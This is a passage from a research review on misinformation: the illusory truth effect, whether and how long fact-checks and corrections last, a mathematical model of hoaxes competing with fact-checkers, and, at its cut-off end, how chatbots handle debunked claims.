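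*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After adjusting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. For news headlines, the effect was 0.17. Further repetitions seem to increase belief by smaller and smaller amounts, as DiFonzo and colleagues found when they showed students rumours about campus life up to nine times.

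Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew enough to recognise them as false. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repeating a statement in different words with the same meaning increased its perceived truth at least as much as repeating it exactly. A new version of an old claim can therefore seem truer because people have encountered the earlier one.

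But the effect can disappear or reverse when people learn that a statement is false. When the first exposure came with a sign that the statement was false, people on average judged repeated statements less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Feedback and information about unreliable sources had the largest effects. Simple labels had no reliable effect, but there were only five results for them. *Debriefing works*, a paper on fabricated news stories, found a similar reversal. After researchers told participants which stories were fake, participants later rated the fake stories they had already seen at 18.88 for truthfulness on average, compared with 22.06 for new fake stories.

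Repetition seems to make a false claim more believable mainly when people don't have in mind that it is false. This includes people who never received a correction and people who received one but forgot it.

### Whether corrections strengthen the claims they repeat

Most corrections have to repeat the claim they address, so some researchers worried that corrections could make false claims more familiar and therefore more widely believed. The main evidence was an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Immediately afterwards, readers could tell the two apart. Half an hour later, they mistook 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. They also viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer.

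Researchers often cited this study when advising communicators to avoid repeating myths. But a correction backfires only if people believe the claim more than they would have without the correction. Although the flyer's readers mistook some myths for facts, they might have believed even more myths if they had never seen it. Their worse opinion of the vaccine is stronger evidence of a backfire, but some may have been reacting against a message that challenged their views on vaccination.

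Later experiments mostly did not find that corrections backfired. Cameron and colleagues tested several ways of correcting flu vaccine myths, including the same flyer, and measured people's knowledge beforehand and a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions. The flyer reduced them most, and the version that gave facts without repeating the myths reduced them least. Swire and colleagues also found no backfire on average, even among people over 50 tested three weeks later.

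Corrections should be most likely to backfire when they introduce people to a claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this with 1,718 people in three experiments. Overall, people who had seen only the corrections did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections, though the results varied somewhat between experiments. The experiments used obscure claims and tested people's beliefs a week later. In the first experiment, the corrections had only a "FALSE" label and a red cross, because an explanation would have made them easier to remember.

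Leaving the false claim out of a correction also seems to bring little benefit. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that put the myth first, put the fact first or gave only the fact, and format made little difference across four experiments. In one of them, 588 people read corrections of climate myths, and their overall accuracy afterwards was similar for all three formats (3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 on a five-point scale). The exception was a single question, on which people who had read the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with about 88% in the other two groups.

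Corrections rarely backfire, probably because they label the claim as false as well as making it more familiar. As long as people remember the label, it outweighs the familiarity, and repeating the claim may help them connect the label to it. Wahlheim and colleagues found that corrections that stated both the false detail and the true one produced the most lasting change. However, participants saw these corrections for 16 seconds, twice as long as the others, which may explain some of the advantage.

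In a study by Wahlheim and colleagues, some corrections seemed to backfire. When people did not recognise that a headline had been corrected, they sometimes rated it as more accurate than they had at the start. But this may be because people who have come to believe a headline are less likely to say it was corrected. After a month, people still believed corrected headlines less than uncorrected false ones, even when the analysis included headlines whose corrections they had forgotten.

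### When the claim comes back

When a debunked claim resurfaces, some people have never seen it, some remember that it is false, and others recognise it but have forgotten that it was labelled false. The experiments suggest that this third group can be large within a month of a correction, and that familiarity misleads them most. Some of them may even vouch for the claim because they remember being told it was true. They are not necessarily worse off than if nobody had corrected them, because average belief usually stays below its level before the correction.

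Craig and Vijaykumar (2023), in *One Dose Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when people see a claim again after it has been corrected. They asked 468 adults in the United Kingdom to rate ten false claims about COVID-19, such as that garlic cures it. Belief fell after the participants saw World Health Organization graphics correcting all ten. The participants then read ten messages styled as forwarded WhatsApp posts. Five messages each presented a different claim as true, and the other five repeated corrections. Belief rose again for the claims presented as true and stayed low for the rest.

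People can thus return to a false claim within minutes of a correction if somebody asserts it again. Forgetting probably explains little of this effect, since the experiment took place in one session. Some of the false messages also cited supposed research, which may have persuaded participants because it seemed to be new evidence. To test resurgence more directly, researchers could wait until many participants had forgotten the correction and then show some of them the claim again.

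## How long corrections last and what makes them last longer

Most of what researchers know about how fast corrections wear off comes from panel experiments, in which they question the same people more than once. Suppose they recruit 1,000 parents and choose 500 at random to read a correction of the claim that playing Mozart to children raises their IQ. The other 500 read about something else. All the parents rate the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) straight after reading and again two weeks later. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference between their average ratings that is too large to be a fluke is the effect of reading the correction.

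If the uncorrected parents average 60 on the first day and the corrected ones 40, the effect is 20 points. If the averages two weeks later are 60 and 52, the effect has shrunk to 8 points. The share of the effect remaining is

share = (u₂ − c₂) / (u₁ − c₁)

where *u* is the average rating in the uncorrected group, *c* is the average in the corrected group, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two rounds of questions. Here the share is 8/20, or 40%.

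A low share does not always mean that people have gone back to a false belief. Suppose the corrected parents stay at 40, but a television programme about the research brings the uncorrected parents down from 60 to 48. The share is again 40%, although nobody's belief has regressed. The index that Swire-Thompson and colleagues used would be 0 here, because it follows only the people who received the correction.

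The share is also unreliable when the first effect is small. If a correction moves belief by 2 points at first and by 1 point later, half of the effect remains, but few panels are large enough to distinguish either change from zero.

### Evidence that corrections last

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports the most encouraging results. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The effects varied little between countries, and most were still detectable more than two weeks later.

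Two experiments on immigration found effects that lasted longer. In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, Carnahan, Bergan and Lee (2021) corrected Americans' beliefs about immigration and still found effects up to four weeks later. *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants* describes an experiment in which half of the participants, also Americans, received five statistics about immigration. The statistics improved attitudes towards legal immigrants, mostly among Republicans and others who started with more negative views, and the effects persisted a month later. However, that experiment concerned general misperceptions, not a particular false claim in circulation.

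A correction's effect can still be detectable after most of it has faded. If only a quarter of a 0.59-point effect remained after two weeks, the corrected group would still differ from the uncorrected one by about 0.15 points, a difference that researchers could usually detect in a panel of 2,000 people.

### Evidence that they fade

*Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) studied a claim from the United Kingdom's 2017 general election. The claim was that an influx of migrants from the European Union (EU) had put the National Health Service (NHS) under unprecedented pressure, forcing doctors to take on 1.5 million extra patients in three years. The researchers edited a fact-check by Full Fact, which estimated that EU immigration had added £160 million to NHS costs, while new technologies and better standards of care had added ten times as much, and inflation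 and rising wages eighteen times as much.

Everyone in the experiment rated the claim on a five-point scale. Three groups then read the same fact-check, one seeing it credited to an independent fact-checking organisation, one to The Guardian (a left-wing newspaper) and one to The Daily Telegraph (a right-wing one). A control group read nothing. All 1,841 people rated the claim again at the end of the survey and an average of 16 days later. The effects below are in points on that scale, and the shares are calculated from them.

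| Source named on the fact-check | Effect straight away | Effect about 16 days later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organisation | 0.19 | −0.02 | −11% |
| The Guardian | 0.28 | 0.04 | 14% |
| The Daily Telegraph | 0.30 | 0.06 | 20% |

All three immediate effects were statistically significant, and none of the later ones were. A negative share means the corrected group believed the claim slightly more than the control group did, but a difference of 0.02 points could easily be due to chance.

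The effect disappeared because people who had read the fact-check drifted back, not because the control group learned the truth. For someone in the control group who began in the middle of the scale, where higher numbers mean more disbelief, the researchers' model predicts a rating of 2.81 at the end of the first survey and 2.80 at the follow-up. For a similar person who read the Guardian version, it predicts 3.09 and then 2.84.

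*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), by Je Hoon Chae, Tim Groeling and Hyunjin Song, reports two panel experiments in the United States with 6,983 participants in total. In the first, people read PolitiFact's verdicts on real claims, some true and some false, about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. Participants updated their beliefs straight away, but the effects had largely faded two weeks later.

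The effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 claims faded at least as thoroughly. In 2020, researchers working with the polling firm YouGov showed four fact-checks to randomly chosen people in the United States and Great Britain. Two dealt with supposed treatments (hydroxychloroquine and antibiotics) and two with conspiracy theories, including one that China had made the virus as a bioweapon. The fact-checks immediately lowered ratings of the false claims on a four-point accuracy scale, by 0.23 points in the United States and 0.25 in Great Britain. In the next round of questions, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Great Britain, the researchers found no effect.

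A small effect may have lasted undetected, but the samples were large enough to show that at most about a quarter of the original effect could have survived in the United States, and about a third in Great Britain. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada, where the fact-checks also worked at first, but they questioned each Canadian only once, so those results don't show how long the effects lasted.

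### A published estimate that turned out to be wrong

Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight panel experiments with more than 17,000 people during the 2020 US election campaign. In a 2023 article in the British Journal of Political Science, they reported that 66% of the initial effect of fact-checks on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* (2026) corrects both numbers, lowering the one-week figure to 48.9% and the later one to 34.3%. The 34.3% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the errata withdraw the article's claim that effects remained detectable after more than two weeks. The finding that effects were detectable after one week stands.

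The wrong percentages in the article's main text came from an earlier version of the analysis, and nobody had recalculated them when the models changed. Someone had also copied a block of code from the one-week analysis and only partly edited it, so a calculation that should have used people's answers from the third round used their answers from the second. That calculation had produced the only statistically significant support for an effect after two weeks.

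In the corrected result, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the fact-checks' effect remaining after two weeks runs from −7% to 76%, so the result does not show that fact-checks stop working by then. The data are compatible with an effect that vanished, one that mostly survived, or one that halved every week, which would leave 25%.

The effect's persistence also varied so much between claims that the 34.3% average describes none of them well. The researchers followed six claims into the third round, and fact-checks had initially reduced belief in five of them. The effect was still detectable for only one, the claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about children's separation from their families, and it had hardly shrunk. The other five showed no detectable effect, and for two of them the estimate was in the direction of higher belief.

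### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as lasting. Porter and Wood asked whether an effect was still detectable, while Chae and colleagues emphasised how much of it had faded. Both descriptions could fit the same data. But this difference in definition doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Horvath and colleagues found almost no effect left after about 16 days, while Carnahan and colleagues still found effects after four weeks.

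The difference is also hard to attribute to topic, since both experiments were about immigration, but they corrected different kinds of belief. Horvath and colleagues corrected an explanation of why the NHS was under pressure. EU immigration did add to its costs, but much less than other things did, and readers had to remember that comparison to reject the claim two weeks later. A correction of a simple factual error may be easier to retain. Nobody has tested this properly. The six election claims show that corrections can last for very different lengths of time even when the researchers, method and delay are the same, but six claims are too few to show why one correction lasted.

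What people see after a correction also affects how long it lasts. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, randomly assigned Americans to read different material about climate change over four rounds, with 2,898 people in the last. Articles about the science immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Republicans and people who rejected human-caused climate change. The improvement faded with time, and opinion pieces sceptical of climate science weakened it further, but news about the parties' disagreements over climate change did not. Porter said the benefits of science coverage were "all but eliminated" after people read articles casting doubt on the science, according to *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, a release from IDDP, the George Washington University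 institute that funded the work.

The other panels are harder to interpret because participants go home between the two surveys and read whatever they usually read. Horvath and colleagues ran their first survey in the last weeks of an election campaign in which the NHS claim was prominent, so some participants probably met the claim again before the follow-up. The pandemic experiments took place amid heavy news coverage and rumour about the virus. In both cases, the measured decline combines forgetting with fresh exposure to the claim. When hardly anyone is posting the claim, a correction might therefore last longer than these experiments suggest, and it might weaken faster once the claim returns.

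Survey questions could themselves slow the decline. In the experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, about half of the effect remained after a month for the false claims that they compared with true ones. In Coppock and colleagues' study, about half was gone after a week. The two studies used different calculations and different corrections. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues also asked participants, shortly after each correction, whether they had been told that the statement was true or false. Practice at recalling a correction helps people remember it, and readers of an ordinary fact-check don't get that practice.

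People who strongly believed the NHS claim responded to the fact-check about as much as everyone else. So did people who had often heard the claim, although they were more likely to believe it in the first place. The clearest exception was people who had voted to leave the European Union, who resisted the fact-check when it carried The Guardian's name but not when it came from The Daily Telegraph or an independent organisation. In the COVID-19 experiments, the immediate effect was often larger among people who had started with more false beliefs. These results cover only the size of a correction's effect, and a large effect can still fade quickly.

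All of this evidence covers short periods compared with the life of a resurgent claim. Most of the panels ended within a month. In the longest follow-up, part of the American COVID-19 experiment, researchers surveyed people again seven months after the last fact-checks and found no consistent effect. A claim such as the one about February's calendar can disappear for years, and no panel evidence covers intervals that long.

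### Reminders and repetition

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested whether a small prompt could make a correction last longer. Participants read fact-checks of two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's supposed plans for Medicare cuts and the other about Kamala Harris's supposed support for defunding the police. The researchers randomly varied how long people waited before rating the claims again, so they could trace the decline instead of comparing only two points in time. They also sent some participants "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not show the full fact-check again.

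Without reminders, the correction's effect weakened after about five to seven days. People who received reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks, according to the summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That is roughly double the duration, though from a low base, and the finding comes from two claims about presidential candidates.

Yonsei CommSSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, suggests that corrections fade because the truth stops being "top of mind" when people are online, not necessarily because they forget it. If a reminder that leaves out the evidence can revive a correction, people must still have some memory of it. This is in slight tension with the finding that belief returns mainly when people no longer remember the correction, but both can be true.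 A reminder that arrives while someone can still recall the verdict gives them a chance to rehearse it, which may keep them from forgetting it later. After six months there might be nothing left to rehearse, and Chae and colleagues did not test a first reminder that late.

Contacting readers again is also harder outside a study. Researchers have a list of the people who read their fact-checks, but a fact-checking site usually doesn't know who read an article months earlier, and most people who saw the false claim never read the article anyway. A social media company could contact readers again, since it knows which users it has shown a fact-check to.

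The COVID-19 experiments also tested whether repeating the whole fact-check helps. In each of two rounds, researchers separately chose at random who would read the fact-checks, so some people read them twice, some once and some not at all. The fact-checks lowered belief in both rounds, but having read them in the first round did not detectably change their effect in the second. The seven-month follow-up in the United States also showed no consistent benefit from a second reading. Repetition seems to renew a correction for a while without making it last longer. However, two readings a month or more apart are not much repetition, and the next survey came too late to detect an effect that lasted, for example, six weeks instead of two.

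If that is right, a fact-check is most useful while the claim is circulating. A fact-check published during the claim's first wave will have lost most of its effect on its readers by the second, but showing it to them again should work about as well as it did the first time.

### When the verdict arrives

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a correction lasts longer if it comes before, during or after the claim. In two experiments, a total of 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false news headlines from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

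People who had seen the tags after the headline made 25.3% fewer mistakes than the control group, and those who had seen them with the headline made 8.6% fewer. Tags shown before the headline made little difference, with 6.6% more mistakes in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

These percentages combine true and false headlines, and the advantage of waiting until afterwards came largely from the true ones. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered the average rating a week later by 0.12 points and tags shown at the same time lowered it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tags shown beforehand did not lower it at all. The safest conclusion for debunking is that the verdict should not come before the claim, though it may not matter much whether it comes with the claim or just after it.

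Brashier and colleagues offer a plausible reason why tags worked better after a headline than before it. Someone who already knows that the next headline is false may barely read it, and so never learn to associate it with the verdict. Someone who judges a headline accurate and then learns that it is false gets feedback on a mistake, and people tend to remember surprising feedback. The result also counts against the idea that false beliefs survive mainly because people refuse to change their minds. If that were so, tags shown beforehand should have worked best, because readers would have had no belief to give up.

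The tags gave only verdicts, so the experiment doesn't test "prebunking" in its other common sense of teaching people about the techniques of misinformation before they encounter any. The researchers also point out that their participants had to rate every headline. People who scroll past a post without judging it have made no guess for the verdict to correct, so the advantage of a later tag could be smaller for them.

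### What the correction contains

Some corrections seem equally effective on the first day but differ greatly in effectiveness a month later. Wahlheim and colleagues compared three kinds of correction for false headlines such as "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars" (it was California). One repeated the false detail and labelled it false, one gave only the true detail, and one gave both. They retested 351 people after a week and another 369 after a month.

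Immediately after the corrections, repeating the false detail with a label worked as well as giving both the false and true details, and better than giving only the true one. After a week, the labelled false detail still worked better than the true detail alone, but not as well as both together, which people had seen for longer. After a month, it worked no better than the true detail alone. People who had seen only the labelled false detail were also the least likely to recognise that a headline had been corrected.

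Many social media labels resemble the kind of correction that lost its advantage over time. They mark a post as false, but users have to click through to find out what is true. In an experiment that measured belief only on the day of the correction, such a label would have looked as effective as the full correction. This is a reason to distrust advice about wording that is based on same-day tests.

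Adding a graph can also make a fact-check more memorable. In *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 471 people rated accurate and misleading headlines before and after reading fact-checks, some of which included a graph. People remembered the fact-checks with graphs better, but they did not consistently become better at telling accurate headlines from misleading ones. Remembering a correction better is evidently not always enough to make people's beliefs more accurate. Horvath and colleagues' fact-check of the NHS claim also included a graph, but the fact-check's effect was gone at the follow-up.

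In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues added a multiple-choice question to some of the graphs so that people had to engage with them. This helped participants tell accurate headlines from misleading ones, both immediately and four weeks later, but it did not reduce belief regression. Both results are possible because a stronger correction can fade at the same rate as a weaker one and still leave people better off. Suppose a plain fact-check lowers someone's belief in a claim from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and a month later it is back at 5. A graph with a question lowers it from 7 to 1, and it returns to 3. Each correction has lost a third of its effect, but the person who answered the question believes the claim much less.

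People have to think about whether something is true when they answer a question about a graph, judge a headline before seeing the verdict or respond to a reminder. That may be why these methods did better than simply showing a correction, although no experiment has compared them with one another. Requiring this thought would also make the methods hard to use outside a survey, because people could scroll past the question and researchers wouldn't be paying them to answer it.

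## A model of a false claim in a population that forgets corrections

After people forget a correction, the claim starts circulating again only if somebody repeats it to them, and others may be correcting it at the same time. Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015) combined these processes in a mathematical model in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes* to find how much checking it takes to eliminate a false claim.

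Everyone in the model is undecided, a believer or a fact-checker. Believers spread the claim. Fact-checkers, who need not be professionals, know that it is false and spread the correction. At each time step, an undecided person may adopt a position from their contacts, and a believer has probability p_v of verifying the claim and becoming a fact-checker. Believers and fact-checkers also each have probability p_f of forgetting the matter and becoming undecided again.

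Two more numbers determine how positions spread. The spreading rate, β, is the chance that an undecided person adopts a position in a given step if at least one of their contacts already holds one. The claim's credibility, α, is its advantage over the correction, from 0 (no advantage) to 1. Each believer among the person's contacts counts for 1 + α and each fact-checker for 1 − α, so if α is 0.5, one believer is as persuasive as three fact-checkers. If β is also 0.5, an undecided person who knows one believer and three fact-checkers has a 25% chance of becoming a believer, a 25% chance of becoming a fact-checker and a 50% chance of staying undecided.

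### How much verification eliminates the claim

Suppose the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone has the same number of contacts and those contacts are a random sample of the population. Let S, B and F be the shares of people who are undecided, believers and fact-checkers. In one step, an undecided person becomes a believer with probability

f = β × B(1 + α) / [B(1 + α) + F(1 − α)]

and a fact-checker with probability β − f. The shares stop changing when as many people enter each group as leave it. For the undecided group, this means

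βS = p_f(B + F)

Since B + F = 1 − S, the undecided share is S = p_f/(β + p_f). Believers leave their group by forgetting or verifying, so their share is steady when

fS = (p_f + p_v)B

One solution is B = 0, where the claim has died out. To find the other, insert the formula for f, divide both sides by B and replace βS with p_f(B + F):

p_f(1 + α)(B + F) / [B(1 + α) + F(1 − α)] = p_f + p_v

Now let b be the proportion of believers among people who have a position, B/(B + F). Solving for b gives

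b = [2αp_f − (1 − α)p_v] / [2α(p_f + p_v)]

Multiplying b by B + F, which equals β/(β + p_f), gives the formula that Tambuscio and colleagues published for the share of believers. Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco (2026) reached the same formula in *How neighbourhood ideology shapes misinformation belief in densely tied social networks*, for a version of the model in which credibility also depends on how well the claim fits a person's ideology.

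The proportion b is above zero only if

p_v < p_f × 2α/(1 − α)

The claim dies out if verification is at or above this threshold. When α is 0.5, the fraction 2α/(1 − α) equals 2, so believers must verify at least twice as often as they forget. The threshold is then 0.2 if p_f is 0.1, and 0.4 if p_f is 0.2. The table shows where the population settles if β is 0.5.

| Forgetting (p_f) | Verification (p_v) | Threshold | Undecided | Believers | Fact-checkers |
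|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7% | 20.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 28.6% | 17.9% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 28.6% | 0% | 71.4% |

The second and third rows have the same amount of verification, but the claim dies out in one while nearly 18% of the population still believes it in the other, only because people forget faster there.

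Forgetting helps the claim, even though believers forget as fast as fact-checkers do, because everyone who forgets has to choose again and the claim has the advantage in that choice. Suppose nearly everyone with a position is a fact-checker and only a few people still believe the claim. With α at 0.5 and p_f at 0.1, each believer wins over about 0.3 undecided people per step, while a fraction 0.1 + p_v of believers is lost to forgetting and verification. Gains and losses balance when p_v is 0.2. If p_f doubles to 0.2, twice as many people are choosing again, so each believer wins over about 0.6 people per step, and p_v has to rise to 0.4 to restore the balance.

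The spreading rate β drops out of the threshold because the claim and the correction share it. A higher β means more people have a position, but it does not change which position wins. Assuming a shared rate is generous to the correction. On Facebook, the rumour that the site would start charging reached far more people than the messages correcting it.

Tambuscio and colleagues suggest that enough verification can always remove a claim, even a highly credible one, but their formula does not support this. They require p_f and p_v to add up to less than 1. With p_f at 0.1, the threshold passes 0.9 once α is above about 0.82, and no permitted amount of verification is then enough. A claim can also die out when verification is far below the threshold, because forgetting helps a claim only while people are still talking about it. In one simulation, β was only 0.1 and p_f was 0.7, so people forgot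 faster than they could pass anything on. The believers vanished even though p_v was 0.05 and the formula gave a threshold of 5.6.

Without any verification, b equals 1, and everyone who has a position ends up a believer. Tambuscio and Ruffo (2019), in *Fact-checking strategies to limit urban legends spreading in a segregated society*, studied this case and found that the claim took over even when its advantage was very small. They then made some people permanent fact-checkers, who never forget, and compared where to put them in the network. Few strategies worked well. Putting them on the boundary between two communities could confine the claim to one community, but the claim could still spread to everyone if the boundary had gaps. Giving the role to the people with the most contacts partly limited the claim's spread.

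### Divided networks

Real populations are not well mixed. The 2015 simulations gave similar results on a random network and on one with a few highly connected people, but both networks had the same average number of contacts per person. In *Misinformation Dissemination* (2024), Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco varied the number of links and found more believers in denser networks.

In *Network segregation in a model of misinformation and fact-checking* (2018), Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues split 1,000 simulated people into a gullible group, who found the claim highly credible, and a sceptical group, who gave it low credibility. They varied the fraction of links that stayed within a group and compared slow forgetting (p_f = 0.1) with fast forgetting (p_f = 0.8). To reduce the number of parameters, they set p_v to 1 − α, so gullible people also verified less.

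When people forgot corrections slowly, separating the sceptical and gullible groups increased the number of believers. Sceptics who had learned that the claim was false mostly remembered the correction, so in mixed groups they could pass it on to their gullible contacts. When people forgot quickly, separation made little difference to the total number of believers, but it protected the sceptics. In mixed groups, sceptics kept forgetting the correction and becoming undecided again, which gave their gullible contacts repeated chances to persuade them.

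The paper's threshold for this version helps explain the second result. An isolated group eliminates the claim if p_f is no higher than (1 − α)²/(1 + α²). In one set of simulations, α was 0.05 for the sceptics and 0.9 for the gullible group, which gives thresholds of about 0.90 and 0.006. On their own, the sceptics would have eliminated the claim even with p_f at 0.8, while the gullible group would have kept it at either rate. Any sceptics who still believed the claim therefore did so because of their group's links to the gullible group.

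The benefit of mixing under slow forgetting is less certain. It appeared when the sceptics were only moderately sceptical (α = 0.4), but Tambuscio and colleagues describe segregation as unimportant at the slow rate with the more extreme groups. They suggest that slow forgetting fits conspiracy theories and fast forgetting fits celebrity death hoaxes. If so, contact between believers and sceptics could help against a conspiracy theory but spread a death hoax to people who would otherwise have been rid of it.

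### Why the model does not produce waves

The 2015 paper was partly about resurgence. James Kauffman, a University of Virginia professor thanked in the paper, supplied data on a false story that he had created a letter. He had debunked the story, but it still started spreading again from time to time. The model cannot reproduce this pattern because, with fixed parameters, a claim either settles at a steady level or dies out, and once no believers remain, nobody can restart it.

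Tambuscio and colleagues got repeated bursts when they reintroduced the claim at regular intervals. Each burst fades if verification is above the threshold. With α at 0.5, p_f at 0.1 and p_v at 0.3, each believer wins over about 0.3 people per step while 40% of believers stop believing, so a small group of new believers shrinks by about 10% per step.

That calculation depends on the correction continuing to circulate after the claim has disappeared, which is unrealistic. In the second row of the table, 83.3% of the population are still spreading a correction of something nobody believes. Real people stop discussing a correction when the claim stops circulating. If the claim then returned, there would be few fact-checkers, and an undecided person whose only contacts with a position were believers would adopt the claim with probability β, whatever its credibility. The spreading rate does not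 affect the threshold, but it could matter a great deal at the start of a resurgence.

### A model with outside shocks

*Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media* (Kwon, Cha and colleagues, 2013) includes the push from outside in its model, and *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows* (Kwon, Cha and Jung, 2017) sets out the equations. People in this model are either uninformed or informed, and informed people pass the rumour on. Their influence fades in proportion to t^−1.5, where t is the number of days since they heard the rumour, so somebody who heard it four days ago has an eighth of the influence of somebody who heard it yesterday. Another term allows for regular habits, such as posting more in the evening.

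An earlier model that had these features, called SpikeM, allowed only one outside shock, at the start. Kwon and colleagues added a shock that repeats:

q(t) = a × [1 + sin(2π(t + s)/P)]

Here *a* sets the size of the outside shock, *P* is the number of days between its peaks and *s* shifts the peaks earlier or later. They added the term because rumours on Twitter had several irregular peaks that daily or weekly habits could not explain, while most ordinary news events had only one. They suggest that a peak may occur when a rumour reaches a new audience or a group decides to push it again.

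The fitted shocks do help distinguish rumours from news. The 2017 paper compared 60 rumours with 51 news events, using tweets from 2006 to 2009. With 56 days of data, the model's parameters were enough to classify the events with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of rumours a method finds with the share of its rumour labels that are correct. With only the first few days of data, the parameters were of little use.

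But the model describes the waves without explaining them. Nobody observed the shocks, which are whatever regular push makes the curve fit the data best. The researchers chose a regular cycle for simplicity, but many real triggers, such as floods, are irregular. The model also leaves out corrections and forgetting. Once people are informed they stay informed, so every later wave has to come from people who had not yet joined in. The 2015 model includes both corrections and forgetting but does not produce waves on its own. Adding shocks to it, and letting people stop talking about a correction they still remember, would represent resurgence better than either model does.

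### Measuring the parameters

Tambuscio and colleagues chose their values of β and p_f for the simulations and wrote that the model still needed testing against real hoaxes. Later researchers have often reused these values. *Controlling the Misinformation Diffusion in Social Media* (2024) kept p_f at 0.1 and p_v at 0.05 for most people and treated each step as an hour. At that rate, only about 8% of people would still hold their position a day later. Karimi and colleagues (2026) picked values that avoid trivial results, such as the disappearance of all believers. These simulations show what could happen under various conditions but don't provide evidence about which conditions are real.

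The rate of forgetting is the easiest parameter to estimate. If people forget at a constant rate, a correction that loses half its effect in a week, as in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, is forgotten at about 9% per day. One that loses half in a month, as with some of Swire-Thompson and colleagues' claims, is forgotten at about 2% per day. With α at 0.5, believers would have to verify the claim at a rate of about 19% per day in the first case and 5% in the second to eliminate it. These experiments followed only people who had read corrections, so they don't show how fast believers forget the claim itself. The model assumes that the two rates are equal. If people tend to remember a claim longer than its correction, as some of the memory research suggests, the model makes the claim look easier to eliminate than it is.

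Credibility and verification are harder to measure. Researchers can count posts, but very different conditions can produce the same count. Believers will be a quarter of the people with a position if α is 0.5 and they verify as often as they forget, or if α is 0.8 and they verify twice as often as they forget. Eliminating the claim would require doubling the rate of verification in the first case and quadrupling it in the second. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2020) discusses a similar problem in epidemiology, where models often depend on unmeasured quantities that researchers have to estimate from the data they have.

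Tracking the numbers over time would help, but posts are a poor record of what people believe. *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2021) fitted epidemic models to tweets whose hashtags indicated belief that 5G mobile networks cause or worsen COVID-19. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) estimated a "recovery" rate from daily counts of misinformation, but defined recovery as no longer sharing false claims. Someone who stops posting may have forgotten the claim, checked it or grown bored with it. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to distinguish these possibilities, which have different consequences when the claim returns.

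## Whether chatbots retain corrections or repeat debunked claims

When a debunked claim comes back, some people who see it will ask a chatbot whether it is true. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Both the false claim and its correction can enter the chatbot's answer from its training data or from sources it retrieves.

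A model trains on a fact-check published before its knowledge cutoff only if the developer collects the page and keeps it when filtering the data. The fact-check can then affect answers for as long as the model is in use, even when the chatbot does not search the web. A search can also supply newer fact-checks, but only if it finds them and the model relies on them over the other results.

Models use a fact-check well if they are given the right one. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models rated claims. Using only what they learned in training, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure that balances accuracy across the ratings, where 1 is perfect. Giving them PolitiFact's summaries raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90. Real searches are harder because nobody picks out the relevant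 article in advance.

### What a published fact-check changes

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* (2026), a preprint by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, examines how fact-checks affect models' answers. The researchers took 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations and collected nine responses to each from each of four leading models, for a total of 2,268. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the claim was true.

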